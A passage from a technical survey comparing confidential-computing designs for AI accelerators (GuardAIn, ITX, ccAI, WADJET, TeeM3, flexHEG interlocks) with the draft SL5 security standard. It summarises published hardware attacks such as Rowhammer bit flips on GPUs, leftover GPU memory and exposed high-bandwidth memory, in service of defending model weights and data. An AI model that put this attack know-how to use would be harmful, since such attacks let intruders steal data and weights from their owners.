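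| High-bandwidth memory | Stores the weights and notes as plain text | An attacker could read or change them |

Several of these parts, such as the control processor's operating system and drivers, are small versions of components that GuardAIn removed from the TCB. GuardAIn's own code is short, but the hospital must also trust the kernel and firmware beneath it, and Dhar and colleagues do not give the size of either.

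The NPU's control processor differs from a server mainly in who can run software on it. A server's operating system may run programs from many sources, while the control processor runs only firmware that Huawei has signed. An attacker on the host can reach that firmware only through the commands and data it accepts.

The four Arm cores are more exposed. To use the owners' keys, the encryption program has to load them onto these cores, and a model can also run some of its own operators there. If one of the AI company's operators could read the encryption program's memory, it could take the hospital's key, and encrypting the answers for the hospital would no longer stop the AI company from reading them. Dhar and colleagues do not describe what isolates the encryption program from the model's operators.

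NVIDIA's H100 is also complicated. Gu and colleagues identify three small processors that handle its security. The Foundation Security Processor checks the firmware at start-up, the GPU System Processor manages resources and negotiates keys with the driver, and the Secure Processor appears to set up protected memory and sign attestation reports. An NVIDIA talk attributed setting up protected memory and signing reports to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents attribute both jobs to the Secure Processor. Customers have to trust all three processors either way, because all three are in the TCB, but the uncertainty makes these two jobs hard for outsiders to check.

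An accelerator can be much simpler. The memory in an IPU's tiles always responds in the same time, so the tiles need neither caches nor speculation, which means running instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. Vaswani and colleagues point out that this also removes the side channels that those features create. An attack like SKYFALL, which exploits a CPU's predictions about its cache, would not work on the tiles. ITX still depends on the firmware of two microcontrollers, the CCU and the control unit, but its compiler makes most of the decisions that GuardAIn leaves to a scheduler and a memory manager.

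### Leftover data

In 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from several makers. The GPUs did not clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there, including parts of a language model's answers.

Excluding the host would not have prevented this, because the attacker only needed to run a program on the same GPU. The chip has to clear its own memory. ITX clears the memory of every tile before a job starts. GuardAIn erases the inputs and the model, but Dhar and colleagues do not mention erasing the operators' working space or the buffers inside the AI cores.

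### Changed bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a weakness in DRAM, the type of memory that most computers and accelerators use. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. Rapidly and repeatedly opening one row of cells can drain charge from the rows beside it and change their bits. Researchers have known about this problem in CPU memory for more than a decade.

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first successful attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The attack changed only eight bits, but such changes to a model's weights cut its accuracy by up to 80%.

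In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed bits in the GPU's page tables. These tables record which memory each program may use, and NVIDIA's GPUs store them in the same DRAM as ordinary data. One changed bit can let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from NVIDIA's post-quantum encryption library and weights from a language model. They also reduced models' accuracy from as high as 80% to zero by altering a single branch in a library that PyTorch uses.

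NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can detect and repair errors. AMD's notice about the same research, *GPUHammer*, recommends ECC for AMD's cards too. ECC can slow a GPU by up to 10% and take up about 6% of its memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

It also turned out to be insufficient. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared their own attack with four earlier ones on the same model of card. The counts are for ECC turned off:

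| Attack | Changed bits per gigabyte on an A6000 | Most serious effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Full control of the server, with its IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Full control of the server, even with its IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Full control of the server, with its IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Full control of the server, even with its IOMMU and ECC on |

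ECC on these cards appears to work on 16 bytes at a time. It can correct one wrong bit in each piece and detect two, but three can go undetected. With ECC on, the attack by Lin, Qu and colleagues caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting each error, long enough for a program to use the damaged data. It was then unusable until someone reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. Taking control of the server took about four days of preparation on the A6000, and then less than two minutes. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA published updated guidance in August.

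These results do not transfer directly to confidential computing. The attacks worked on workstation cards that have no confidential mode, and Lin, Qu and colleagues saw no changed bits on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory. But according to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

Excluding the host would not prevent bit flips, because the attacks start from a program on the GPU. Giving each customer a whole chip, as GuardAIn and ITX do, keeps other customers' programs away from the notes. But the AI company's operators still run on the chip. If they could change bits in memory that the NPU's firmware uses, they might get around the rule that every answer must be encrypted for the hospital.

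### Flaws in drivers and firmware

GPUBreach took over the server through NVIDIA's driver, which didn't properly check certain data that the GPU could write. Excluding the host does help here, because an attacker who took over a GuardAIn or ITX host through the same flaw would find only encrypted notes and weights. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver is part of the TCB, so a similar flaw could be much more damaging.

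Programs that run on the GPU can also contain bugs. Lin, Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which memory errors in CUDA code let an attacker redirect a program and tamper with a model. An operator that the AI company has approved could contain such a bug, and the accelerator would run the operator whether or not the host was trusted.

Other weaknesses come from missing features. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) said that confidential mode on a single Blackwell GPU did not yet support key rotation, the regular replacement of session keys. Protected PCIe, the mode for eight Hopper GPUs, did not support it either. NVIDIA warned that an attacker could record traffic encrypted with a long-lived key and try to break it, and advised users to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Excluding the host would not remove this problem, because the accelerator would still need to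 replace its keys.

### Readable data in high-bandwidth memory

The Ascend 910A, H100 and B200 all use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. GuardAIn decrypts the weights and the notes into this memory, so unencrypted data constantly crosses the connections between the processor and the stacks. Dhar and colleagues argue that a cloud provider with physical access cannot compromise the NPU, because everything that enters or leaves it is encrypted. Their argument holds only for data that crosses the edge of the package.

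ITX avoids this exposure because readable data stays in the tiles' memory, which is on the same piece of silicon as the processors. An attacker would have to probe the silicon itself to read it. The disadvantage is that an IPU has far less of this memory than the Ascend has HBM.

Accounts conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts the contents of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, states that code and data stay encrypted during computation. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but does not describe any encryption of HBM.

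NVIDIA's release notes are more specific. They state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic to and from its memory chips, which are outside the GPU's package. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, contains no such statement. NVIDIA left HBM unencrypted on the H100 because it considered memory inside the package safe from common tools such as interposers. The B200 therefore most likely also leaves HBM unencrypted, although NVIDIA does not confirm this in either document. NVIDIA says the newer Vera Rubin system "protects" GPU memory, which could mean encryption or only a firewall.

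Speed is one likely reason for leaving HBM unencrypted. A B200's memory transfers about 8 terabytes per second, and matching that would take 500 encryption engines as fast as ITX's. Faster engines are possible, since the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts memory that runs at about 1.6 terabytes per second. But encryption would also have to hide repeated values and detect old or altered data. Otherwise, it could have the weaknesses that TEE.fail and DDRop exploited in CPUs' memory. The release notes do not describe how the RTX PRO 6000 handles either problem.

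### Opening the package

HBM has no slot where an attacker could insert an interposer. Gu and colleagues describe modern GPU packages as dense layers of connections under protective material, and say that opening one to probe it carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

This defence protects the notes on one particular GPU well, because they are in its memory only while it is running, and a failed attempt destroys them along with the chip. It protects identity keys less well, because an attacker can buy several chips and practise. One success could let a fake accelerator pass attestation until the manufacturer revoked that chip's certificate or customers accepted only chips on a list.

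Some security devices erase their keys when sensors or a fine wire mesh detect that someone has opened the case. Dhar and colleagues describe no such mechanism on the Ascend. NVIDIA's protections cover only simpler tampering. They include disabling the GPU's hardware test port in confidential mode and limiting the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. The GPU also destroys its session keys when it resets.

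Vaswani and colleagues wanted ITX to resist glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power or clock to cause a mistake, such as a skipped security check. On the prototype, however, an attacker may find the exposed wiring easier to exploit.

### Power and timing

A cloud provider can measure how much power an accelerator uses without opening anything. Power use varies with the calculation, so it can reveal information about the data or the keys. Neither GuardAIn nor ITX guarantees protection against this.

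NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because detailed measurements of activity inside the chip could reveal what it is computing. Developers can turn them back on in a separate mode, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. Turning off the counters does not prevent someone from measuring the GPU's power use with a meter on the power supply.

Gu and colleagues list earlier attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that used electromagnetic signals or cache timing. They note that attacks on GPU hardware typically assume the attacker shares the GPU with the victim. GuardAIn and ITX prevent sharing, which rules out another customer's spy program but not measurements from outside.

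It is unclear how much of a large model an outside observer could recover. Many cores work at once, which blurs the signal, but a data owner working with the cloud provider could send the same input thousands of times and average the measurements. The encryption program may be an easier target than the model, because its key is only 128 bits long and protects a whole session.

### Depending on one manufacturer

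Excluding the host removes the need to trust a CPU maker, but the customer must still trust the accelerator's maker and has no evidence from anyone else to check.

Huawei designed the Ascend chip, programs its root key and signs its firmware. It also employed the researchers who designed GuardAIn and assessed its security. NVIDIA similarly signs its GPUs' firmware, publishes the measurements that customers compare with attestation reports, and runs the service they use to check whether a GPU's certificate is still valid. An attacker who controlled NVIDIA's signing systems could therefore make altered firmware look genuine at every check.

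ITX also depends on its chips being manufactured as designed. Its production process would detect replaced firmware and fake security chips, but not a change to the circuits themselves. Vaswani and colleagues treat the factory as hostile but trust the finished IPU and CCU packages. If someone at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured the IPU, had added a hidden circuit that leaked data, the chip would still have a genuine key, run genuine firmware and have valid certificates.

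Buying accelerators from two makers would not solve this. A customer could run each request on both and compare the answers, which might expose a chip that computes false results. But the notes and the weights could then be stolen from either chip.

### Whether one chip is easier to secure

A supporter of excluding the host could concede all these weaknesses and still argue that one exposed, well-studied chip is easier to secure than a whole server. Engineers could focus their reviews and tests on a single product, and its maker could remove the features that cause security problems.

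The accelerator is in the TCB in every design that decrypts data on it, including NVIDIA's. Leftover data, changed bits and readable HBM would threaten the hospital just as much if it also had to trust the CPU, so they don't justify trusting the host. Only flaws in the accelerator's new duties, such as GuardAIn's memory lock, are reasons to keep the host in the TCB.

The claim that the chip is well studied is harder to defend. The A6000 had been on sale for years before anyone published a Rowhammer attack on it. Within 14 months, researchers could change about 7,000 times as many bits on the same model of card. Outsiders also cannot inspect NVIDIA's security firmware or GuardAIn's code.

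Concentrating trust in one chip also makes that chip a more valuable target. If every server in a data centre uses the same accelerator, one flaw exposes all of them. The maker can replace faulty firmware, but it cannot repair memory cells or permanent start-up code in chips that customers already own.

The reply is most convincing for an accelerator like the IPU, which has no caches or speculative execution and keeps unencrypted data on its own chip. It is less convincing for the Ascend 910A, where a flaw in a Linux kernel or a driver could still give the host access to unencrypted data.

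## Moving enforcement to a small separate component

Few accelerators are as simple as the IPU. Another way to shrink the TCB is to put the checks in a small device between the host and the accelerator, both of which can stay complex. The device would hold the keys, control what reaches the accelerator and encrypt whatever comes out.

The accelerator would still compute on unencrypted notes, so its flaws could expose them inside the chip. But if all its output had to pass through a separate device that encrypted it with the hospital's key, even an accelerator with malicious firmware could not send the host a readable copy. It could still leak a little information through the size and timing of its messages.

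### What the device must see

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 report by Petrie and Aarne, estimates that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. The table applies this to the data rates of an H100 and a current network card:

| Position of the device | Traffic it could check | Data rate | Encryption cost, as a share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
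| Network card | Data moving between servers | 100 GB/s | 0.4% |
| PCIe connection | The host's commands and data | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink | Data moving between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory | Every read and write of that memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

A device can check only the traffic that passes through it. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to remote memory, explains that a programmable network card can check every remote request and keep its rules out of the host software's reach. Amazon's Nitro and NVIDIA's BlueField cards already handle security functions in this way. But commands from a host to an accelerator in the same server don't pass through the network card, so the card cannot exclude that host by itself. A device on the PCIe connection can check those commands, but not traffic over NVLink.

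The device must also check a whole job before releasing any of it to the accelerator. This is one of three conditions that *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) sets for a device that approves an accelerator's jobs. The other two are that the device must be the only route to the accelerator and must remember which approvals it has already used. In a simulation, El-Hadedy joined the start of one approved job to the end of another. When the device checked each instruction separately, the accelerator started an unapproved combination in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. The device released none of these combinations when it checked whole jobs.

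### ccAI's controller on the bus

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, put a controller between the server's PCIe bus and an accelerator that has no confidential mode. All PCIe devices exchange data in packets, and each packet's header gives its type, sender and destination. The controller uses the header to choose one of four actions:

| Packet | Action |
|---|---|
| Any packet from an unauthorised sender | Block it |
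| Notes, weights or results | Decrypt it on the way in or encrypt it on the way out, and check for changes |
| Commands and settings | Check for changes, and check sensitive values such as the location of the page table |
| Interrupts and routine status requests | Pass it on unchanged |

ccAI still requires a CPU TEE. The hospital's notes arrive in a confidential virtual machine, which also runs the accelerator's ordinary driver. As in NVIDIA's mode, software there encrypts the notes and passes them through a bounce buffer. But the controller decrypts them, not the accelerator, and sends them on as plain text over a private PCIe link. When the job ends, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory.

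An attacker who breaks the CPU's TEE can read the notes before they reach the controller. ccAI also trusts the accelerator's firmware. ccAI's main benefit is that it gives older accelerators roughly the same protection as NVIDIA's confidential mode without changing their hardware, drivers or applications.

The researchers built the controller on an FPGA and tested it with three NVIDIA GPUs, a Tenstorrent NPU and a GPU from the Chinese company Enflame. They report an overhead of 0.05% to 5.67%. With Llama 2 7B on an A100, single requests took at most 0.71% longer, while batches of 24 or more took over 5% longer. In one measurement, the wait for the first token increased by 6.13%, slightly above the reported range.

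These results depend on sending fewer messages between the virtual machine and the controller. Without this and the team's other optimisations, requests took about eight to ten times as long. Wang, Tang and colleagues contrast their results with slowdowns of more than 20% on the H100, although other studies found much smaller slowdowns on the same chip.

Each controller serves one accelerator and does not protect NVLink. The design also does not yet support NVIDIA's SXM modules, which don't plug into a standard PCIe slot. Supporting them would require a public description of the data format their connector uses.

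### Checking commands without a trusted virtual machine

The hospital and the AI company could remove the virtual machine from ccAI's TCB by agreeing on keys directly with the controller. But the driver would then run on the untrusted host. ccAI's controller can verify who sent a command and whether anyone changed it, but not whether the owners approved the job.

WADJET makes that check for a much simpler accelerator, a matrix multiplier on a small FPGA board. Each job consists of 12 settings, including the addresses of the input, weights and output, so the check covers the data locations that GuardAIn's sequence check appears to leave out. A separate trusted board encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. A gate in front of the accelerator decrypts the whole job, checks its authentication tag and rejects any job whose number is not higher than the last. The gate then enters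 the settings itself, because the host can reach them only through the gate.

El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 attempts to change a job or send it twice. El-Hadedy also proved that the gate's release logic works for every possible input, assuming the encryption circuit checks tags correctly. The gate added about 10 microseconds per job, not counting the time the trusted board took to approve and send it.

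That delay is small compared with the multiplier's jobs, which typically took 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds. A large GPU can need nearly 200 submissions per token, so the same delay would add about 2 milliseconds to each token unless the gate approved many operators together. An outside designer would also have to work out which of the GPU's commands were safe, and much of NVIDIA's software is closed-source. WADJET does not protect the data itself, so El-Hadedy suggests pairing it with a design like ccAI.

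### A guard around every core and accelerator

*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026), from the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden, puts the checks on the chip but outside the parts that compute. It divides the chip into tiles, each built around a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A trusted communication unit connects each tile to the chip's internal network. A tile can't contact another until the kernel, the core of the operating system, sets up a channel between them.

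In M3, the institute's earlier system, the kernel could change these channels at any time, so every program had to trust it. TeeM3 limits the kernel's power in two ways. First, a memory region can have a registered owner, and the memory's communication unit blocks every other tile, including the kernel's, from accessing that region. Second, a program can lock its tile's channels. The kernel can then propose a new channel, but it takes effect only if the program accepts it.

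The kernel can still reset a tile and might then try to load its own program at the other end of an existing channel. Each reset therefore advances a counter, which invalidates the tile's old channels. Like an excluded host, the kernel can stop the work but cannot read it.

Suppose the hospital's software is on one tile and an AI accelerator is on another. Once both are locked, the accelerator can exchange data only with the hospital's software, even if its maker hid a malicious circuit inside. A root of trust on a separate tile signs a report of the software and channels, so the hospital can check them before sending any notes.

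Asmussen and colleagues tested an FPGA prototype with an encryption accelerator and a hashing accelerator, but not an AI accelerator. Protection added less than 5% to the running time of three tasks. In separate tests designed to stress the checks, access to main memory slowed by less than 1.5% and access to faster on-chip memory by up to 20%.

The trusted hardware is 1.8 times smaller than M3's, at 39,000 lookup tables (the basic logic elements of an FPGA) compared with 69,100, and the trusted software is 3.42 times smaller. The hardware count excludes the core or accelerator that processes the data, though the owner must still trust it to compute correctly.

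*A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma) presents a chip layout with a real AI accelerator in such a tile. The communication unit takes up 7.7% of the tile's area. But the accelerator performs 32 billion operations per second, and an H100 about 60,000 times as many, so the layout is weak evidence of the overhead of guarding a data-centre chip.

TeeM3 is intended for devices such as industrial robots, medical wearables and cars. Its threat model excludes Rowhammer and power measurements. It also excludes physical attacks unless the designer adds memory encryption. Asmussen and colleagues suggest adding similar locks to an IOMMU to protect accelerators connected by PCIe. In most servers the IOMMU is part of the CPU, so this would put the CPU back into the TCB.

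### The proposed interlock

The interlock is a proposed separate processor on the accelerator's data path. It is part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a scheme that would let AI developers prove to regulators or treaty partners how they used their chips. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggested an "accelerator interlock" that instructions must pass through. Petrie and Aarne later developed the idea in more detail but have not built an interlock. The only flexHEG prototype they mention measures power use.

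The interlock would treat the accelerator as a black box. Software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two particular matrices. A small "guarantee processor" would then recalculate randomly chosen parts of the result and compare them with the accelerator's answer. Each number in a matrix product depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, so checking one number in the product of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about one 67-millionth of the computation needed for the whole product.

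Such spot checks can detect widespread cheating. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, 300 random checks would find at least one error about 95% of the time. If only one number were wrong, the same checks would find it about once in 220,000 attempts, so they would be of little use against an operator that hid a few bits of the weights in each answer.

The guarantee processor must also receive the real inputs and results. It could read them from the accelerator's memory by DMA, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those reads. Spot checks do not show whether the accelerator did undeclared work.

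To keep data secret, the interlock would encrypt everything that leaves the protected enclosure and give the keys only to approved chips. This could stop a host from adding an unapproved accelerator to a group. Each sender would use one key for all its recipients to save work, so a compromised recipient could forge messages from that sender.

For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne prefer a component that replaces the network card. It would monitor traffic between servers but not everything the local host sends to the accelerator. Full control requires an interlock on every route into the chip.

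An attacker could also wire around the interlock, so the interlock needs an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the accelerator. The enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and still allow repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

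### Built-in and separate protection compared

| | Built into the accelerator | ccAI | TeeM3 | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owners trust | The accelerator, plus a CPU TEE in NVIDIA's case | The controller, the accelerator, a CPU TEE and the virtual machine | The communication units, root of trust, on-chip network and tiles that handle the data | The guarantee processor and enclosure, with less trust in the accelerator |
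| Changes to the accelerator chip | New circuits for ITX, new firmware for GuardAIn | None | A new chip layout around existing core designs | None for a network card, new circuits if built in |
| Measured slowdown | Under 0.1% for GuardAIn with Llama models, over a third in NVIDIA's worst case | Up to about 6% | Under 5% in accelerator tests | None measured |
| Physical bypass | Usually requires opening the package | Tap the private PCIe link | Tap the external memory or probe the chip | Break the enclosure |
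| Time to deployment | NVIDIA's is on sale, ITX and GuardAIn are prototypes | Prototype works with existing accelerators | Research prototype that needs a new chip | An estimated 2–4 years if easy to add, longer if built in |

The slowdowns come from different tasks and hardware, so they do not show which approach is fastest.

Adding a small separate device can enlarge the TCB. ccAI adds a controller without removing the CPU, the virtual machine or the accelerator from the TCB, so its owners trust more parts than NVIDIA's do. A separate device reduces risk only if it can contain failures in a part the owners would otherwise have to trust. Suppose the accelerator has a 5% risk of compromise and the device has a 1% risk. If the device fully contained the accelerator's failures, the risk to the data would fall from 5% to about 1%. The device's own failure would still expose the data, because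 it holds the keys.

Protection built into the accelerator defends against physical attacks better than a separate controller does. ccAI sends unencrypted data over a link outside the accelerator's package, where an attacker could insert an interposer. The design relies on a sealed case with pressure and temperature sensors to detect such tampering, but the researchers do not report trying to break into the case. Moving the controller into the accelerator's package would remove the exposed link, but the controller could then no longer protect accelerators that customers already own.

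A separate device may be easier for outsiders to inspect than NVIDIA's closed firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends an open-source guarantee processor, perhaps based on Caliptra or OpenTitan, both open roots of trust. An open design does not require a separate device, however, because the manufacturer could also put such a processor inside the accelerator.

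If the manufacturer is willing to help, accelerators already in data centres can use new firmware like GuardAIn's, which avoids adding hardware to each server. If not, data centres could add a controller like ccAI's, the only one of these designs shown to work with unmodified AI accelerators. An interlock built into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until such chips displace older ones in frontier AI development, including 1 to 4 years to add the interlock to all the leading designs.

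## What the security standard asks for and what vendors sell

Chip makers are unlikely to spend years on protections against the host unless large customers ask for them. The most detailed request so far is version 0.1 of the draft SL5 Standard for AI Security (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026). It calls for accelerators that keep secrets from the host without relying on the CPU, and none of the main vendors appears to sell one.

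### Where the standard comes from

SL5 is short for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level should withstand a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
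| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency's routine operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The task force that wrote the standard is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the group, and its roughly 50 participants include AI companies, chip providers and data-centre operators. The task force wants US AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so.

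OpenAI and Anthropic have a long way to go. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had said that its safeguards did not cover state attackers with previously unknown exploits, and that no leading developer could stop them.

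### What the accelerator must do

The standard adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The accelerator requirements apply inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated networks that hold a company's most sensitive models. Contracts to buy accelerators must specify six features:

| Feature | Control | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | IA-3, in section 3.3 | Accelerators authenticate each other "without host-mediated trust" |
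| Root of trust | SC-28(3), in section 3.9 | "The host system cannot access this key storage" |
| Memory isolation | SC-49, in section 3.9 | "The host cannot override these policies even with privileged access" |
| Encrypted links | SC-8(1), in section 3.9 | Accelerators "cryptographically protect all data transmitted over chip-to-chip interconnects" |
| Checks on firmware and operators | SI-7(9), (10) and (15), in section 3.10 | "approved workloads cannot be exploited by a compromised host to exfiltrate confidential information" |
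| Tamper protection | SR-9 and SR-9(1), in section 3.8 | Protection "extends to all contexts where confidential data exists in plaintext" |

SC-8(1) also requires the accelerator to lock the host out before decrypting and to encrypt the results before letting the host back in, which is the order GuardAIn follows. Thiergart and colleagues cite GuardAIn's first version, Ascend-CC.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs meet some of the standard's requirements. They have a root of trust, sign attestation reports and can encrypt NVLink. But Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a CPU TEE. SC-49 requires the accelerator to control the isolation settings. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the virtual machine on the host has full authority to configure the GPU.

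GuardAIn and the ITX prototype, which do exclude the host, would also fail to meet the standard. Neither encrypts the links between chips or protects all its readable data and keys from physical tampering.

Buyers would have to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, checking that the host cannot reach protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chips refuse unsigned firmware. Such tests could expose a missing feature or a careless mistake, but probably not a circuit hidden in the chip at the factory.

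### Why the request is urgent

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company could change its network rules in the three to six months that the task force allows, but could not get a new chip designed in that time. Security circuits have to be in the chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the design to the factory.

Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for a built-in interlock, which is a rough guide to the timing. Counting from March 2026, that means late 2029 to early 2034, so even the fastest case would barely meet the target. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

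Some of the features may not need new silicon, however. GuardAIn needed only new firmware for its memory lock and sequence check, and NVIDIA might be able to reduce Blackwell's dependence on the CPU in the same way. Only NVIDIA can say by how much, because the relevant firmware is closed. Tamper protection and encryption between chips are harder to add later. GuardAIn did its encryption in software, and it was slow.

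### Two routes to confidential inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator in a confidential system. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. In the second, the system attaches an accelerator with no protection of its own to a TEE on the CPU, and the CPU's hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only that TEE can use the accelerator. In the second design, data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and they warn that this approach "is not airtight".

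An accelerator with its own TEE can receive data in two ways. If the decryption key is available only inside the accelerator, the host passes along encrypted data, and the system needs no other TEE. If the accelerator shares a key with software on the CPU, that software handles plain text and needs a TEE as well. The paper's example of an accelerator with its own protection is NVIDIA's H100, whose confidential mode shares keys with the CPU. The paper names no product that needs only the accelerator's TEE.

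Excluding the host also achieves little if the cloud provider can obtain the key another way. Companies usually keep such keys in a key management service, which decrypts data only for approved programs. If the service belongs to the cloud provider, an attacker who takes over the AI company's administrator account could add their own program to the approved list and decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. The AI company could run the service on its own machine, but would then have to secure that machine and check attestation reports correctly. It could instead run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves.

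For models at SL4 or SL5, RAND's conditions effectively require the last option. RAND also asks for a TEE that resists physical attacks and runs only audited, signed code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the key service must reject old versions of that code, or an attacker could use a flawed one to get the key.

### What customers can use now

| Product or design | Main protection | Is the host trusted? |
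|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin | TEEs on the GPU and the CPU | Yes, the CPU and a confidential virtual machine |
| AMD accelerators attached through SEV-TIO | A confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU | Yes, the CPU and the virtual machine |
| Google TPUs in Private AI Compute | A CPU TEE and locked-down TPU servers | Yes |
| AWS Trainium | AWS's Nitro System | Yes, Nitro and the customer's operating system |
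| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips and a reduced operating system | Yes, but the host is much smaller |
| Huawei Ascend with GuardAIn | New firmware on the NPU | No, but it is a research prototype |
| Graphcore IPU with ITX | New circuits and a security chip | No, but it is a research prototype |

In its instructions, NVIDIA treats the host as part of the protected system. *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* tells customers to record each deployment's CPU TEE, server model and firmware along with its GPU details. *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* adds the BIOS version, secure boot and the IOMMU. A customer who changes one of these can no longer assume that NVIDIA's tests apply.

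Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on private data. It combines TPUs with a TEE on AMD processors, so a break in AMD's protections could affect it.

AWS builds its Trainium servers on Nitro, a set of separate cards and a small hypervisor that handle jobs such as networking and storage. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed Nitro so that its own staff have no access to customers' data, wrote this into its service terms and had an outside company check it. This protects the hospital's notes from an AWS administrator, but not from an attacker who takes over the operating system that the AI company runs on the server, because that system controls the accelerator.

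In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute to handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. The servers use Apple's own chips, in which the CPU and the GPU share the same memory, so there is no separate accelerator that could lock the host out. Apple instead removed as much as it could from the host. The operating system is a cut-down version of the one on Apple's consumer devices, with no remote login or general debugging tools. Apple lists every version of the server software in a public log. A phone encrypts its request for particular servers and sends it only if their attestation matches an entry in the log.

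Outsiders can therefore find out which software handles their data, but they can't do this with NVIDIA's closed firmware. A flaw in the operating system could still expose a request, and customers must trust Apple, which designs the chip, writes the software and runs the data centre.

Neither Graphcore nor SoftBank, which bought it in 2024, has announced an IPU with ITX for sale. GuardAIn remains a prototype on the Ascend 910A. Customers therefore cannot buy any accelerator that has been shown to exclude the host without relying on a CPU TEE.

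### Protecting the weights without new chips

An AI company worried about theft can act now, because Thiergart and colleagues also describe measures that work with ordinary accelerators. Most of these rely on controlling the building, the code and the network.

Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* argues for controlling the building where the hardware runs. It cites a rule Microsoft published in 2000, that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. The essay argues that encrypted memory and attestation have not changed this. Attacks such as TEE.fail support that view for CPUs.

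The SL5 standard requires accelerators to be kept in windowless rooms built to the US government's rules for intelligence material. At least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Shielding on the racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. These measures would make it very hard for an attacker to install an interposer or measure emissions.

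The rule that only tested and signed code may run inside a Weight Enclave also stops programmers from typing in new code and running it directly. Running less software on the host also helps, as Apple's servers show. If an AI company removed remote login, unused drivers and other services from its servers, an intruder would have fewer ways in.

The most unusual measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. It relies on models being much larger than their answers. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, while a token of text takes up about 4 bytes. If a thief could use the whole connection, copying the model would take the following times:

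| Limit on outgoing data | Equivalent output | Full copy, 2 TB | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kilobytes per second | 1,000 tokens per second | 16 years | 4 years |
| 400 kilobytes per second | 100,000 tokens per second | 58 days | 14 days |
| 4 megabytes per second | 1 million tokens per second | 6 days | 1.4 days |

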